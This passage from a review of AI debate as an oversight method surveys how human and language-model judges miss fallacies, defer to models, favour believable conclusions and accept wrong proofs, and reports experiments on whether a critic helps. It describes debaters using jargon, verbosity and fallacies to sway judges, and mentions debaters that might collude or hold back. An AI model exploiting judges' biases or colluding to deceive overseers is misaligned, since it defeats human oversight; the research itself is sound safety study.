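Experts also disagree about what counts as valid. Five of the 12 mathematicians at Loughborough rejected the one argument that Selden and Selden regarded as a real proof, and the 12 split evenly on an argument from calculus. Some objections were to the presentation, but others were more serious, for example that the calculus argument did not specify which definitions it relied on. *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues, 2013) also found substantial disagreement among 109 mathematicians about a single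 undergraduate argument. If training rewarded arguments that judges called valid, the reward would depend partly on how much each judge likes to see spelled out.

### Emotional wording

Emotional wording makes fallacies in ordinary prose somewhat harder to identify. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) started with short fallacious arguments collected from teaching materials. One was that ferrets must make wonderful pets because more and more people keep them. Language models rewrote these arguments to arouse an emotion such as joy or fear, for instance by adding a sentence about the pleasure of watching a ferret play, and people then judged both versions.

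People's accuracy in judging whether an argument was fallacious fell by 5.5 per cent. Their F1 score for naming the type of fallacy, which accounts for both missed and mistaken labels, fell by 14.5 per cent. Both figures are relative, so an accuracy of 80 per cent, for example, would fall to 75.6 per cent. People rated the emotional versions as only slightly more convincing than the originals. They detected fallacies better when they felt enjoyment than when they felt fear or sadness.

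Some of the drop may come from the rewriting. In a check of 200 rewritten arguments, 89 per cent kept the fallacy, so some answers marked wrong may have been about arguments whose reasoning had changed. The arguments were also only a sentence or two long. Chen and colleagues tested whether style distracts people from a flaw in plain view, not whether people notice a flaw that shows only when they compare distant passages of a long argument.

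### Rhetoric inside a debate

Debate is supposed to help with this because an opponent can point out the trick. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues tested whether rhetoric still sways judges when there is an opponent. Two language models argued about who was guilty in a detective story, one accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Each gave an opening account of the facts, an argument and a rebuttal. The judges read the debate but not the story.

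Each of four stories had one plain debate and 16 manipulated ones. In a manipulated debate, one side kept returning to a fact from its opening (anchoring), reasoned fallaciously, described ordinary evidence in professional-sounding terms (jargon), or argued at greater length (verbosity). The researchers applied each of these four techniques to each side in two versions, which gives 68 debates in all. They recruited 400 people online, paid a bonus for choosing the real culprit, and excluded 31, nearly all for reading implausibly fast. Each of the remaining 369 judged one debate.

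| Technique | People who saw it | Shift towards the manipulated side | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 74 | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacy | 76 | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 75 | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | 72 | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| All four | 297 | 8.6 points | 2.9 to 14.2 |

Taken together, the techniques moved votes towards whichever side used them (p = .002). None had a statistically significant effect alone, and there was no evidence that their effects differed in size.

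The pooled shift of 8.6 points is an average that doesn't show how the effect differed between the two sides. The side that spoke first won 66.9 per cent of votes when it used a technique and 49.7 per cent when its opponent did. The reported shift is half of this 17-point gap, because moving the technique from one side to the other counts as two shifts. In the plain debates, however, the first side won 70.8 per cent. Using a technique therefore didn't raise the first side's share, and the whole gap came from debates where the second side used one. Only 72 people judged plain debates, so the 70.8 per cent may be too high by chance.

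Liu and colleagues also had six language models judge every manipulated debate first. They kept a debate only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away, and otherwise they generated a new version. The figure of 8.6 points therefore comes from debates that had already swayed at least one model, and unselected debates would probably have had a smaller effect. The selection is realistic in one way, because a debater trained to win would also keep whatever had worked on its judge. However, the researchers told their models which techniques to use and did not train them.

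A bigger limitation is that the opponent could not respond to the manipulation. The researchers rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal but left the other side's speeches as they were in the plain debate, so the opponent could not point out any fallacies. The experiment shows that hearing an opposing case doesn't by itself protect judges from rhetoric, but it can't show whether judges would have changed their minds if the opponent had pointed out the fallacy.

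Leaving the opponent's side unchanged matters most when interpreting the result for verbosity, which had the largest estimated effect. The longer speeches added another relevant reason, supported by facts, that the opponent never answered. A judge who moved towards that side may have been responding sensibly to more evidence.

Only the fallacy condition was about bad reasoning. It used seven kinds of fallacy, including some that a reader can spot in one sentence, such as hasty generalization, and others that require reading the whole argument, such as assuming the conclusion. The 76 people in this condition were spread across all seven kinds, and the interval runs from a small effect in the opposite direction to a shift of 18 points. The result therefore doesn't show how often people accept an argument that is invalid as a whole.

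Few judges recognised the manipulation. After voting, 55 per cent of those who had seen a manipulated debate reported noticing some biased arguing, but so did 49 per cent of those who had seen a plain one. Only 30 per cent identified the manipulating side, and 11 per cent the technique. In the fallacy condition, 6 of 76 people identified both. Judges who identified the manipulating side had voted for it less often than those who did not (48 per cent compared with 63 per cent). Noticing the manipulation may have helped them resist it, but they answered after voting and may simply have called the side they had rejected biased.

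Confidence did not indicate accuracy either. People who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. Familiarity with the technique did not affect whether people followed it.

Nine of the 242 people whose explanations the researchers analysed said their main reason was that something in the case contradicted something else. Of the reasons people gave, this was the closest to a check on the whole argument. All nine were right, but they had all judged the same story, which was the easiest of the four. Eight of them had seen a manipulated debate, and two of those eight sided with the manipulator, compared with 63 per cent of everyone else. The numbers are tiny, but they fit the idea that looking for contradictions protects a judge better than looking for bias.

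The study also reports that judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. The researchers attribute this to speaking order, but the truthful side always spoke first in the same two stories and second in the other two, so the difference could equally mean that the stories in which it spoke first were easier. Results from judges who explained their votes also suggest this, since they did much worse on one of the stories in which the truthful side spoke second than on any of the others.

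### Deferring to the model

A judge can also do well without assessing the argument. Bowman and colleagues found that people who chatted with a language model answered difficult multiple-choice questions better than either the people or the model could alone. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the conversations. For the factual questions, they propose that people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. This is simpler than the apparent explanation, that people were questioning the model critically.

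Suppose a person takes a test of 100 questions with four options each. She knows 20 of the answers and guesses another 20 correctly, for a score of 40. A model gets 75 right, including 60 of the 80 she doesn't know. If she answers the 20 she knows and copies the model on the rest, she scores 80 and beats the model without evaluating any of its answers or arguments. The same strategy would not help her catch a more capable model that was wrong about something she didn't know.

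The evidence for this explanation is indirect. People sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a correct answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one. Accuracy was highest when people didn't talk to the model at all. Deference would explain this pattern, but people may also talk longer about harder questions and get more of those wrong. The pattern did not appear on questions about long stories that people had no time to read, where they would rarely have known the answer themselves.

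Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 106 British freelancers. Each answered 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they gave a first estimate, saw GPT-4's answer and reasons, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Half also received the model's suggestions about what to look up.

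The model answered 75 per cent of the questions correctly. People who received its suggestions got 73 per cent right and the others got 74 per cent, so even after hours of research, those with suggestions were no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer. Their confidence in the model's answer rose after the research even when it was wrong, though by less than when it was right. It was reasonable for them to trust the answer initially, since they knew that the model was usually right. The further rise in confidence when the answer was wrong is the problem, because their research was supposed to help them identify wrong answers.

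Many people explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model. One wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became more confident in the final answer whenever they found support for any of the claims behind it. If so, an argument with plausible steps and an invalid whole exploits this error. Someone who confirms that the model stated a legal rule correctly has checked one step, but the rule may not apply to the case, or an exception may override it.

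The subjects were far outside the freelancers' knowledge, and the model's suggestions were often poor. Specialists reviewed the questions the model got wrong and thought only 39 per cent of its suggestions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer. The freelancers also had no opposing debater to tell them which claim to look up or which exception the model had left out.

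## How language-model judges check arguments

Debate training needs far more verdicts than people can supply, so another language model usually acts as the judge. A researcher writes a prompt containing instructions, the question and the debate transcript, and the model replies with some reasoning and a verdict that a program can read. The verdict may be a choice between two answers, a score, or a label for each step. In *Hard2Verify*, for example, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) divided mathematical solutions into numbered steps and asked models to end their review with a list giving a yes or no for each step.

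The judge receives the arguments and their presentation as one stretch of text, so its verdict can depend on the order, length and style of the speeches as well as their reasoning.

### Order and skilled advocates

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), Feng, Wang and colleagues had models compare the same two answers twice, swapping their order the second time. A consistent judge would prefer the same answer both times. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was inconsistent on 25.3 per cent of 1,120 pairs, and Llama 3 8B on 76.2 per cent. These are small models, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were also inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases, where one model had written all the answers and they were close in quality. Some of this inconsistency is due to chance, because a model can give different verdicts on an identical prompt. People also gave inconsistent verdicts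 on about a third of complex comparisons.

A judge may also favour whichever side argues more skilfully. Suttle and Lillis (2026) measured this in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, using 15 appeal-court cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one judge had dissented in each case, so experts disagreed about the right answer. Models of varying skill argued both sides, and other models decided each case after reading the facts and the arguments. Suppose a model judge finds for the landlord 70 per cent of the time when the landlord has the better advocate, and 40 per cent when the tenant does. The law and the facts are the same, so the 30-point difference comes from the advocates.

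A difference of zero would not be ideal either, because a judge that no argument can persuade gains nothing from hearing a debate. Suttle and Lillis want a judge that is open to persuasion but not too open. In a hard case it is difficult to say how open is too open, because a better advocate may have found a better legal point. They also found that how persuadable a model seems depends on whether it hears one advocate or two, so tests with a single advocate may be a poor guide to how it would judge a debate. Earlier research they review found that larger models and models trained to reason at length are harder to persuade.

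### Believable conclusions

Models, like people, are more likely to call an argument valid if its conclusion is believable. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, built 1,280 syllogisms whose conclusions were either true, such as "some dogs are canines", or false, such as "some dogs are cats". They asked ten models to judge whether the arguments were valid, immediately or after writing out some reasoning. The table shows how often two of the models judged each kind of argument valid, next to Evans, Barston and Pollard's 1983 results for people.

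| | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89% | 56% | 71% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, immediate answer | 100% | 61% | 33% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, reasoning first | 99% | 93% | 13% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B, immediate answer | 97% | 61% | 9% | 3% |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning first | 95% | 93% | 1% | 0% |

The comparison is rough because the people judged different syllogisms, but people and models seem to make different kinds of errors. People mostly erred by accepting invalid arguments with believable conclusions. This is the more harmful mistake in a debate judge because it rewards bad arguments. The models more often rejected valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, and writing out their reasoning removed most of the bias in both directions. But a syllogism has only two premises, so this result doesn't show that writing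 out the reasoning helps as much with a fifty-step argument.

Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models. Each layer of a language model turns the text into a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these numbers over the arguments that a model called valid and subtracted the average for those it called invalid. Adding the resulting difference, known as a direction, to the model's numbers pushes the model towards answering "valid". The researchers found a second direction in the same way for statements the model called true or false. Adding the direction for "true" while a model was judging validity often changed its verdict to "valid".

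The two directions were also similar, scoring between about 0.5 and 0.64 on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The direction for validity was nearly unrelated to one for harmlessness. Models with more similar directions tended to show more bias. Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that models conflate validity with truth because most valid arguments in their training text also have true premises. When the models reasoned first, the bias was much smaller but the directions were about as similar, so their similarity can't explain why reasoning helps.

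The researchers then tried to remove the bias. They subtracted a model's average internal activations when judging truth from its average when judging validity, and added 1.5 times the difference to its activations while it judged validity. In Qwen2.5-32B, the average effect of a conclusion's believability on accuracy fell from 34.8 percentage points to 7.2, but overall accuracy rose only from 81.6 to 82.2 per cent.

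### Noticing a flaw and identifying it

A judge can reject a bad argument for the wrong reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested for this with long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban. Experts had marked the errors in the solutions. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had to decide whether each solution or sentence was flawed and, if so, what was wrong with it.

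For one set of 191 difficult science questions, experts tried to make flawed solutions convincing to a non-expert with internet access. GPT-4o distinguished flawed solutions from correct ones about as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, but it was much worse at identifying the error. On these questions and a set of mathematics problems, a model that was also given the correct solution found errors that models had missed without it.

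Almost all the models were better than individual clinicians at spotting errors in medical answers. Recchia and colleagues chose medical questions that GPT-4 mostly got wrong and showed clinicians its answers. Clinicians judging alone accepted 56 per cent of the flawed answers and identified the error in only 34 per cent. They may have deferred to GPT-4, as the freelancers in the earlier experiment seem to have done. One clinician agreed with GPT-4 on 69 per cent of the first 149 questions, but on only 58 per cent of the rest, after the researchers had warned that it did poorly on such questions. The warning made no difference to the other clinicians.

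Experts did far better with computer programs, accepting only 2 per cent of the flawed ones. Unlike a clinician checking a diagnosis, a programmer can run a program on a test case and see it fail. Experts also easily beat every model at Lojban, identifying 87 per cent of the errors.

People and models both had trouble with explanations that reached the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons. Experts identified the problem in 26 per cent of these explanations, compared with 60 per cent of a broader set of flawed explanations, and the models' scores also fell. This looks like belief bias in longer arguments. But Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that the experts may also have disagreed about which of several problems to name.

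### How often models accept wrong proofs

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 888 proofs that language models had written for university mathematics problems, some from doctoral examinations. Mathematicians had decided whether each proof was valid and, if not, where it went wrong. The last column of the table gives the share of invalid proofs that each judge rejected with an explanation that agreed with the mathematicians'.

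| Judge | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected | Wrong proofs rejected for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (extra-high effort) | 26.7% | 21.1% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.4% | 21.9% | 55.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.0% | 33.1% | 50.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.0% | 6.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.1% | 3.6% | 35.0% |

Claude Opus 4.8 rarely rejected a correct proof, but it accepted most of the wrong ones. GPT-5.5 rejected more of both. When it correctly rejected a proof, its explanation was wrong or incomplete about a quarter of the time, so models much stronger than GPT-4o still sometimes notice a flaw without correctly identifying it. Stronger models released since this test probably accept fewer wrong proofs.

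The figures would be lower for an ordinary mixture of proofs, because Kong and colleagues removed the obvious cases. They had another model check each proof several times and kept only those on which its verdicts varied. A debater trained to win would also be unlikely to submit obvious cases.

Models that wrote better proofs also tended to reject more incorrect proofs, with a rank correlation of 0.78 across 11 models and 31 problems (1 would mean identical rankings). Similarly, proving the theorem themselves seemed to help Selden and Selden's students check other people's proofs of it. However, the models that wrote better proofs also tended to reject more correct ones, so some of the correlation may come from strictness rather than skill.

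GPT-5, an older model, seems to do better on easier material. Pandit and colleagues collected 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems, of which 158 were flawed. GPT-5 accepted only 10 of the flawed solutions (6 per cent), while Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 41 per cent and GPT-4.1 about 80 per cent. But GPT-5's low figure is partly due to the scoring. A judge rejected a solution if it marked any of the roughly nine steps as wrong, so it could easily reject a flawed solution without finding the actual error. When asked for the first error, GPT-5 identified it correctly in only 63 per cent of the flawed solutions.

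Grading partly correct proofs accurately is harder. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, asked models to sort 1,000 olympiad solutions into correct, almost correct, partly correct and incorrect. The most accurate model, OpenAI's o3, chose the right category 54 per cent of the time, about twice as often as guessing would.

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, put errors into correct solutions and compared language models' marks with those of experts. On a scale where 1 means identical marks and 0 means the agreement expected by chance, two experts' agreement with each other was 0.76. The models' agreement with experts stayed below 0.70 when they had a correct solution and a marking scheme, and reached at most 0.53 when they had neither, as a debate judge normally would. Even with both, three of the four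 models examined most closely gave on average between 1.4 and 2.2 marks too many out of seven. The test had only 48 solutions to six problems, so small differences between models mean little.

### Flawed steps and flawed structure

Only some of the accepted proofs looked right at each step but failed as a whole. Kong and colleagues sorted GPT-5.5's 112 wrong acceptances by the kind of error it missed. In 25 cases the error was structural, meaning that the argument was incomplete or referred wrongly to an earlier step. In 11 others, the proof pursued the wrong goal or misread the problem. To catch the errors in these 36 cases, about a third of the total, a judge would often need to compare distant parts of the proof or compare the proof with the question.

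Of the remaining 76 cases, 74 involved what the researchers call reasoning errors. They count these together with the structural errors and conclude that judges struggle mainly with failures that require looking at the whole argument. This is hard to accept without a finer classification, because the reasoning errors include circular arguments, which can extend over many pages, but also wrong calculations and false claims, which a reader can find in one line. The counts also cover only the errors that GPT-5.5 missed. Without the number it caught, it's impossible to tell whether structural errors are harder to notice or just common.

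GPT-5.5 also rejected 95 correct proofs, 94 of them over things that did not matter, such as customary omissions and choices of notation. The students in Selden and Selden's study made similar objections. A judge with this habit would favour careful presentation over sound reasoning.

Labelling each step right or wrong is an awkward way to report a missing case because, as Pandit and colleagues acknowledge in their instructions to human annotators, there is "no concrete step to mark". They give the example of a proof that had to cover both odd and even numbers but considered only the odd ones. Human annotators objected, but the judge, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, approved the step. The same model also approved a solution that proved an equation for one value and then treated it as true for all of them, which is like concluding that x² always equals x because it does when x is 1.

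Judges also misjudge how much an error matters. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out that one wrong claim can undermine everything after it, even when each later step follows correctly. The o3-based grader in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) often gave partial credit when a whole proof depended on a false claim, treating the error as a missing explanation. It also accepted elaborate arguments too readily. For example, one proof by a Gemini model worked only if certain paths never crossed, which the model had not checked. This may be a counterpart to the human preference for fluent text, with the judge favoring technical sophistication rather than ease of reading.

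Checking an argument sentence by sentence does not always help. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), GPT-5.4 checked 21 research-level proofs, 11 of them valid, either as a whole or one sentence at a time. Both methods missed the false statements embedded in the invalid proofs and reported nonexistent gaps in valid ones. The sample is small, but it suggests that dividing a hard proof into sentences does not make the sentences easy to judge. By contrast, the checkers that Chu and colleagues tested often missed an insufficient argument whose steps were all sound.

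### More reasoning or more judges

Letting a judge reason for longer can reduce these errors. When Pandit and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B from low to high, the model's score for judging steps rose from 60 to 71 out of 100. Taking a majority vote of up to 16 quick verdicts from the same model made almost no difference. Voting can cancel out random slips but not errors that the model makes every time.

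A panel of different models is more promising. Feng and colleagues found that panels could improve consistency by up to 15 per cent. But a panel will be consistently wrong if all its members find the same bad argument convincing. Discussion before the vote could make this worse, because one judge could persuade the others to accept its mistake when they might have made different mistakes voting separately.

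Agreement among repeated verdicts is especially weak evidence when a model checks its own work. In *TCS-BENCH* (2026), a test on research problems in theoretical computer science, Gemini 3.1 Pro's repeated verdicts were unanimous in 93.4 per cent of the cases where it accepted its own proof, so unanimity did little to distinguish its correct proofs from its incorrect ones. Critiques from a different model were much more informative, favouring a correct proof over an incorrect one 85 to 90 per cent of the time. The o3-based grader likewise made more errors on o3's solutions than on those of other models. A judge that comes from the same model as the debaters may overlook the same flaws they do.

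## Experiments on whether an opposing debater helps the judge

A judge who misses a flaw when reading alone may recognise it once an opponent points it out. Researchers measure how much an opponent helps by comparing judges who read a debate with judges who hear from a single advocate or answer with no help. Debate has clearly helped in some of these experiments and made no difference in others.

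### Hidden passages and visible problems

In 2018 Irving and colleagues tested debate on image classification. The debaters revealed information that helped a limited judge classify images more accurately. Early experiments with written debates were less successful. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave short debates about hard reading-comprehension questions to people who couldn't see the full text. According to Carro and colleagues, the debates did not make their answers more accurate.

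Michael and colleagues had more success a year later, when judges who could not read the story did better with debate than with consultancy. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues also hid the text from the judge, but used language models as debaters. Quanta Magazine reports that model judges chose the right answer 76 per cent of the time after the researchers optimised the debaters to be persuasive. Without a debate, they were right 54 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing.

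Consultancy was a weak baseline in this experiment. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael says that the model judge believed the consultant about 90 per cent of the time. If the consultant argues for the wrong answer in half of the cases, such a judge can be right at most 60 per cent of the time, because it must believe at least 80 per cent of the dishonest consultants. A less gullible judge might have narrowed the gap between consultancy and debate.

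The advantage of debate shrinks when the judge can read the passage too, which suggests that some of the advantage came from debaters finding evidence for the judge. One quotation may settle whether a character lied to her brother, for example. Kenton and colleagues tried debate on mathematics, programming and logic problems that the judge could see in full. Debate still beat consultancy when the researchers assigned the consultant's answer, but by less, and it did not consistently beat a judge who answered the question directly. It sometimes lowered accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

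### What a critic adds

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues published the most detailed experiment on visible problems. One model, the proposer, wrote a solution. A second copy of the model, the critic, worked through the solution and declared whether it agreed. Both then gave two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defended the solution alone.

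The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems with hidden tests for checking solutions, and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid.

The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1 because a judge can reach a respectable accuracy by approving everything. If 60.8 per cent of the solutions are correct, that judge is right 60.8 per cent of the time. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for correct solutions and one for incorrect ones. Each F1 score combines the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that are right with the share of solutions of that kind that the judge finds. A judge who approves everything would score about 76 out of 100 on the correct solutions but 0 on the incorrect ones, because it finds none of them, and its macro-F1 would be about 38.

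The table gives macro-F1 for the five pairs of models. In the "solution only" condition, the judge saw no speeches at all.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Critic's first message only | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
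| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |

Debate improved on consultancy by 14 to 16 points in the first three pairings and made no detectable difference in the other two. When the judge was given simpler instructions, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7 points. The researchers consider the 7-point estimate more reliable.

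The judges improved mainly by approving fewer wrong solutions. Wrong approvals fell from 18.3 to 8.3 per cent of all verdicts for the Gemini pair, from 27.7 to 18.5 per cent for Opus and from 16.0 to 8.7 per cent for the larger Qwen pair. Wrong rejections stayed below 4 per cent throughout. Reducing wrong approvals is more useful for training because a wrong approval rewards faulty reasoning, while a wrong rejection only withholds a reward from a correct solution.

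Almost all of the gain came from the critic's first message. In the three pairings that benefited, judges who saw only that message reached the same verdict as judges of the full debate on 94 to 99 per cent of the questions. Leaving out the later speeches also saved money, cutting the estimated cost of each puzzle from 49 cents to 13 for the Gemini pair. The later speeches might still be useful in training, but this experiment did not test that.

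On the programming problems, the researchers tried adding a second consultant, who independently wrote and defended another solution. This made no significant difference to the larger Qwen judge and made the smaller one worse, so the benefit did not come simply from giving the judge more to read.

In June the same three researchers discussed the results in a post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026). A commenter objected that macro-F1 favours judges who approve and reject in more balanced proportions, even if they are guessing. Elasky and colleagues replied that, for the larger Qwen pair, guessing in the same proportions as the judge would score 49.8 for debate and 48.7 for consultancy, a difference far too small to explain the result. Debate also raised ordinary accuracy by 7.6 to 10.9 percentage points in the three pairings that benefited.

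### How a criticism changes the verdict

One programming problem asked for a program that builds a tree (a branching diagram). Given the number of nodes, n, and a target, s, the program has to arrange the nodes so that the sizes of all the subtrees add up to s, or report that this is impossible. The proposer's program ruled out any s below n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. This comes from attaching every other node directly to the root, so that the root's subtree has n nodes and each of the other n − 1 subtrees has one.

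When the judge saw only the solution, it traced the problem's examples and one trivial case, found that they worked, and approved the program. The critic then pointed out the correct minimum. The judge derived it again and tried n = 3 and s = 3, which neither debater had tested. For that input, the program would try to build a tree even though the smallest possible total is 5, so the judge rejected it.

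On the puzzles, judges often checked a solution against the proposer's stated rule without asking whether the rule was right. Between 89 and 100 per cent of their wrong approvals happened this way. In one case, the proposer described the answer as four copies of the original grid, two of them flipped. One of the puzzle's own examples contradicted this rule, but the judge found that the rows matched it and approved an answer with 165 wrong cells.

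In the debate on that puzzle, the critic objected that the answer contained the original grid twice, but later dropped the objection. The judge still checked it, found that the original appeared only once in each of the five examples, and rejected the answer. A judge needs this kind of help when an argument is plausible at each step. Every row followed from the proposer's rule, and the critic gave the judge a reason to compare the rule with the question.

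### When the judge can use a critic

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for debate to help. The first is that the critic must tell correct solutions from incorrect ones better than the judge does when reading the solution alone. In the gpt-oss pair, the critic was slightly worse at this than the judge, and in the smaller Qwen pair it was better by only 0.7 points.

A critic adds nothing if the judge can already assess solutions as well as the critic can, even if the critic is better at checking solutions than at writing them. All five proposers were better at checking. The larger model in each pair solved between 60 and 74 per cent of the problems but correctly judged between 76 and 91 per cent of the solutions.

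The second condition is that the judge must verify the criticism rather than treat it as testimony. A judge treats it as testimony when it summarises what each side said and decides whom to believe. The researchers had Claude Opus read samples of the judges' correct verdicts and label those in which the judge had done its own checking. In the three pairings that benefited, the judge had checked for itself in at least 91 per cent of the debates. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82 per cent of its correct verdicts in consultancy but only 31 per cent in debate, and the smaller Qwen judge's share fell from 67 to 53 per cent. No person has verified Claude's labels, but the drop for gpt-oss is too large for a few doubtful cases to explain.

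In one gpt-oss debate, the critic correctly warned that the program failed when its input was 0. It printed 4 instead of 1. The judge responded with a table stating that the program had a special rule for 0 and printed 1, but the code had no such rule. The judge approved the program with a stated confidence of 99 per cent, even though the critic had told it exactly where to find the flaw.

Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment cannot show whether either matters without the other. With only five pairings, the conditions may also reflect some broader difference in ability.

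### Checking the critic or copying it

The successful judges may have verified little for themselves. In the June post, Elasky and colleagues write that the judge is probably "just rubber stamping" the critic's verdict, even though it is instructed to check. This is hard to reconcile with the high rates of checking in their paper, unless much of that checking was not genuine.

Based on the published counts, a judge that always copied the critic would have been right on about 91 per cent of the puzzles in the Gemini pair, 78 per cent in the Opus pair and 89 per cent of the programs in the larger Qwen pair. The real judges were right on about 92, 81 and 88 per cent. The judges therefore added little to the critics' verdicts, although judges that checked everything carefully and usually agreed with the critics would have produced similar totals.

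Cases where the critic was wrong are more informative. On the programming problems, the larger Qwen judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it gets right, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop is expected, because the questions critics get wrong are likely to be harder. The judge and critic also came from the same model family and may share blind spots.

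A stronger judge benefits less from an opposing debater. For the larger Qwen pair, the researchers used the critic's model as the judge too. Separately, they removed the judge's instructions to be sceptical and construct its own tests. The table gives macro-F1 on the programming problems.

| Judge | Instructions | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 69.2 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 77.4 | 84.7 |
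| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 80.5 | 83.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 82.0 | 83.9 |

With simpler instructions, the smaller judge's debate scores barely changed, but its consultancy scores rose until the difference was no longer statistically significant. The original instructions had apparently made this judge worse at consultancy and so exaggerated the benefit of debate. They could also lead a judge to invent faults. In one debate, both sides correctly said that a program worked, but the judge overruled them because of a bug that the previous line of code already prevented. However, the simpler instructions made the gpt-oss judge worse.

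The June post also adds three pairings on mathematics problems, and debate beat consultancy in two of them. For gpt-oss, the macro-F1 was 74.6 with debate, 68.2 with consultancy and 75.0 when the judge saw only the solution. Debate avoided the harm done by a one-sided defence but did not improve on having no speeches. The smallest Qwen judge did better with the solution alone (62.5) than with a debate (57.5). Only the larger Qwen pair did better with debate than with either consultancy or the solution alone.

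The critic in these experiments was free to agree, and under its instructions both sides could win if the solution was correct. The same commenter said this sounded more like a grader with some extra structure than like adversarial debate. The criticism matters because the proposers' wrong solutions were honest mistakes, so the results are better evidence about catching mistakes than about resisting a debater who is trying to deceive.

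*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) used opposed debaters and varied how capable the models were. More capable judges did better, while a debater arguing the wrong side gained little from being more capable. The results assume that both debaters argue in earnest, so they don't cover debaters that collude or hold back.

### People and models with mistaken beliefs

The judges in the experiment by Michael and colleagues had no strong opinion before the debate, but in October 2026 Carro and colleagues tested judges who often started with a mistaken opinion. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably also believe that American policy on them in the 1970s dealt with exploratory research, when it actually limited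 an existing market.

Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the opposing statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. Judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate. About half of the people in each condition held the mistaken general belief. The table shows the percentage who chose correctly. The models answered from their own knowledge.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
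|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The improvements for people and GPT-5.2 and the decline for Gemma were statistically significant. Consultancy did not help people, whose accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could easily be due to chance.

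The gain of 16 points for people probably overstates the benefit. The debate group happened to start well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve than the consultancy group. The two groups finished only about 9 points apart. Another group, who read a debate before discussing it together, rose from 52.0 to 63.0 per cent after reading. That rise was not significant after correction for multiple tests, but it makes a low start less likely to be the only reason the first group improved.

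Some people read a debate on one subtopic and then answered a question about another within the same topic. Their accuracy was 58.4 per cent, compared with 50.6 per cent before the debate, but this result was not reliably better than guessing. If the difference is real, people were revising their general belief rather than just memorising an answer.

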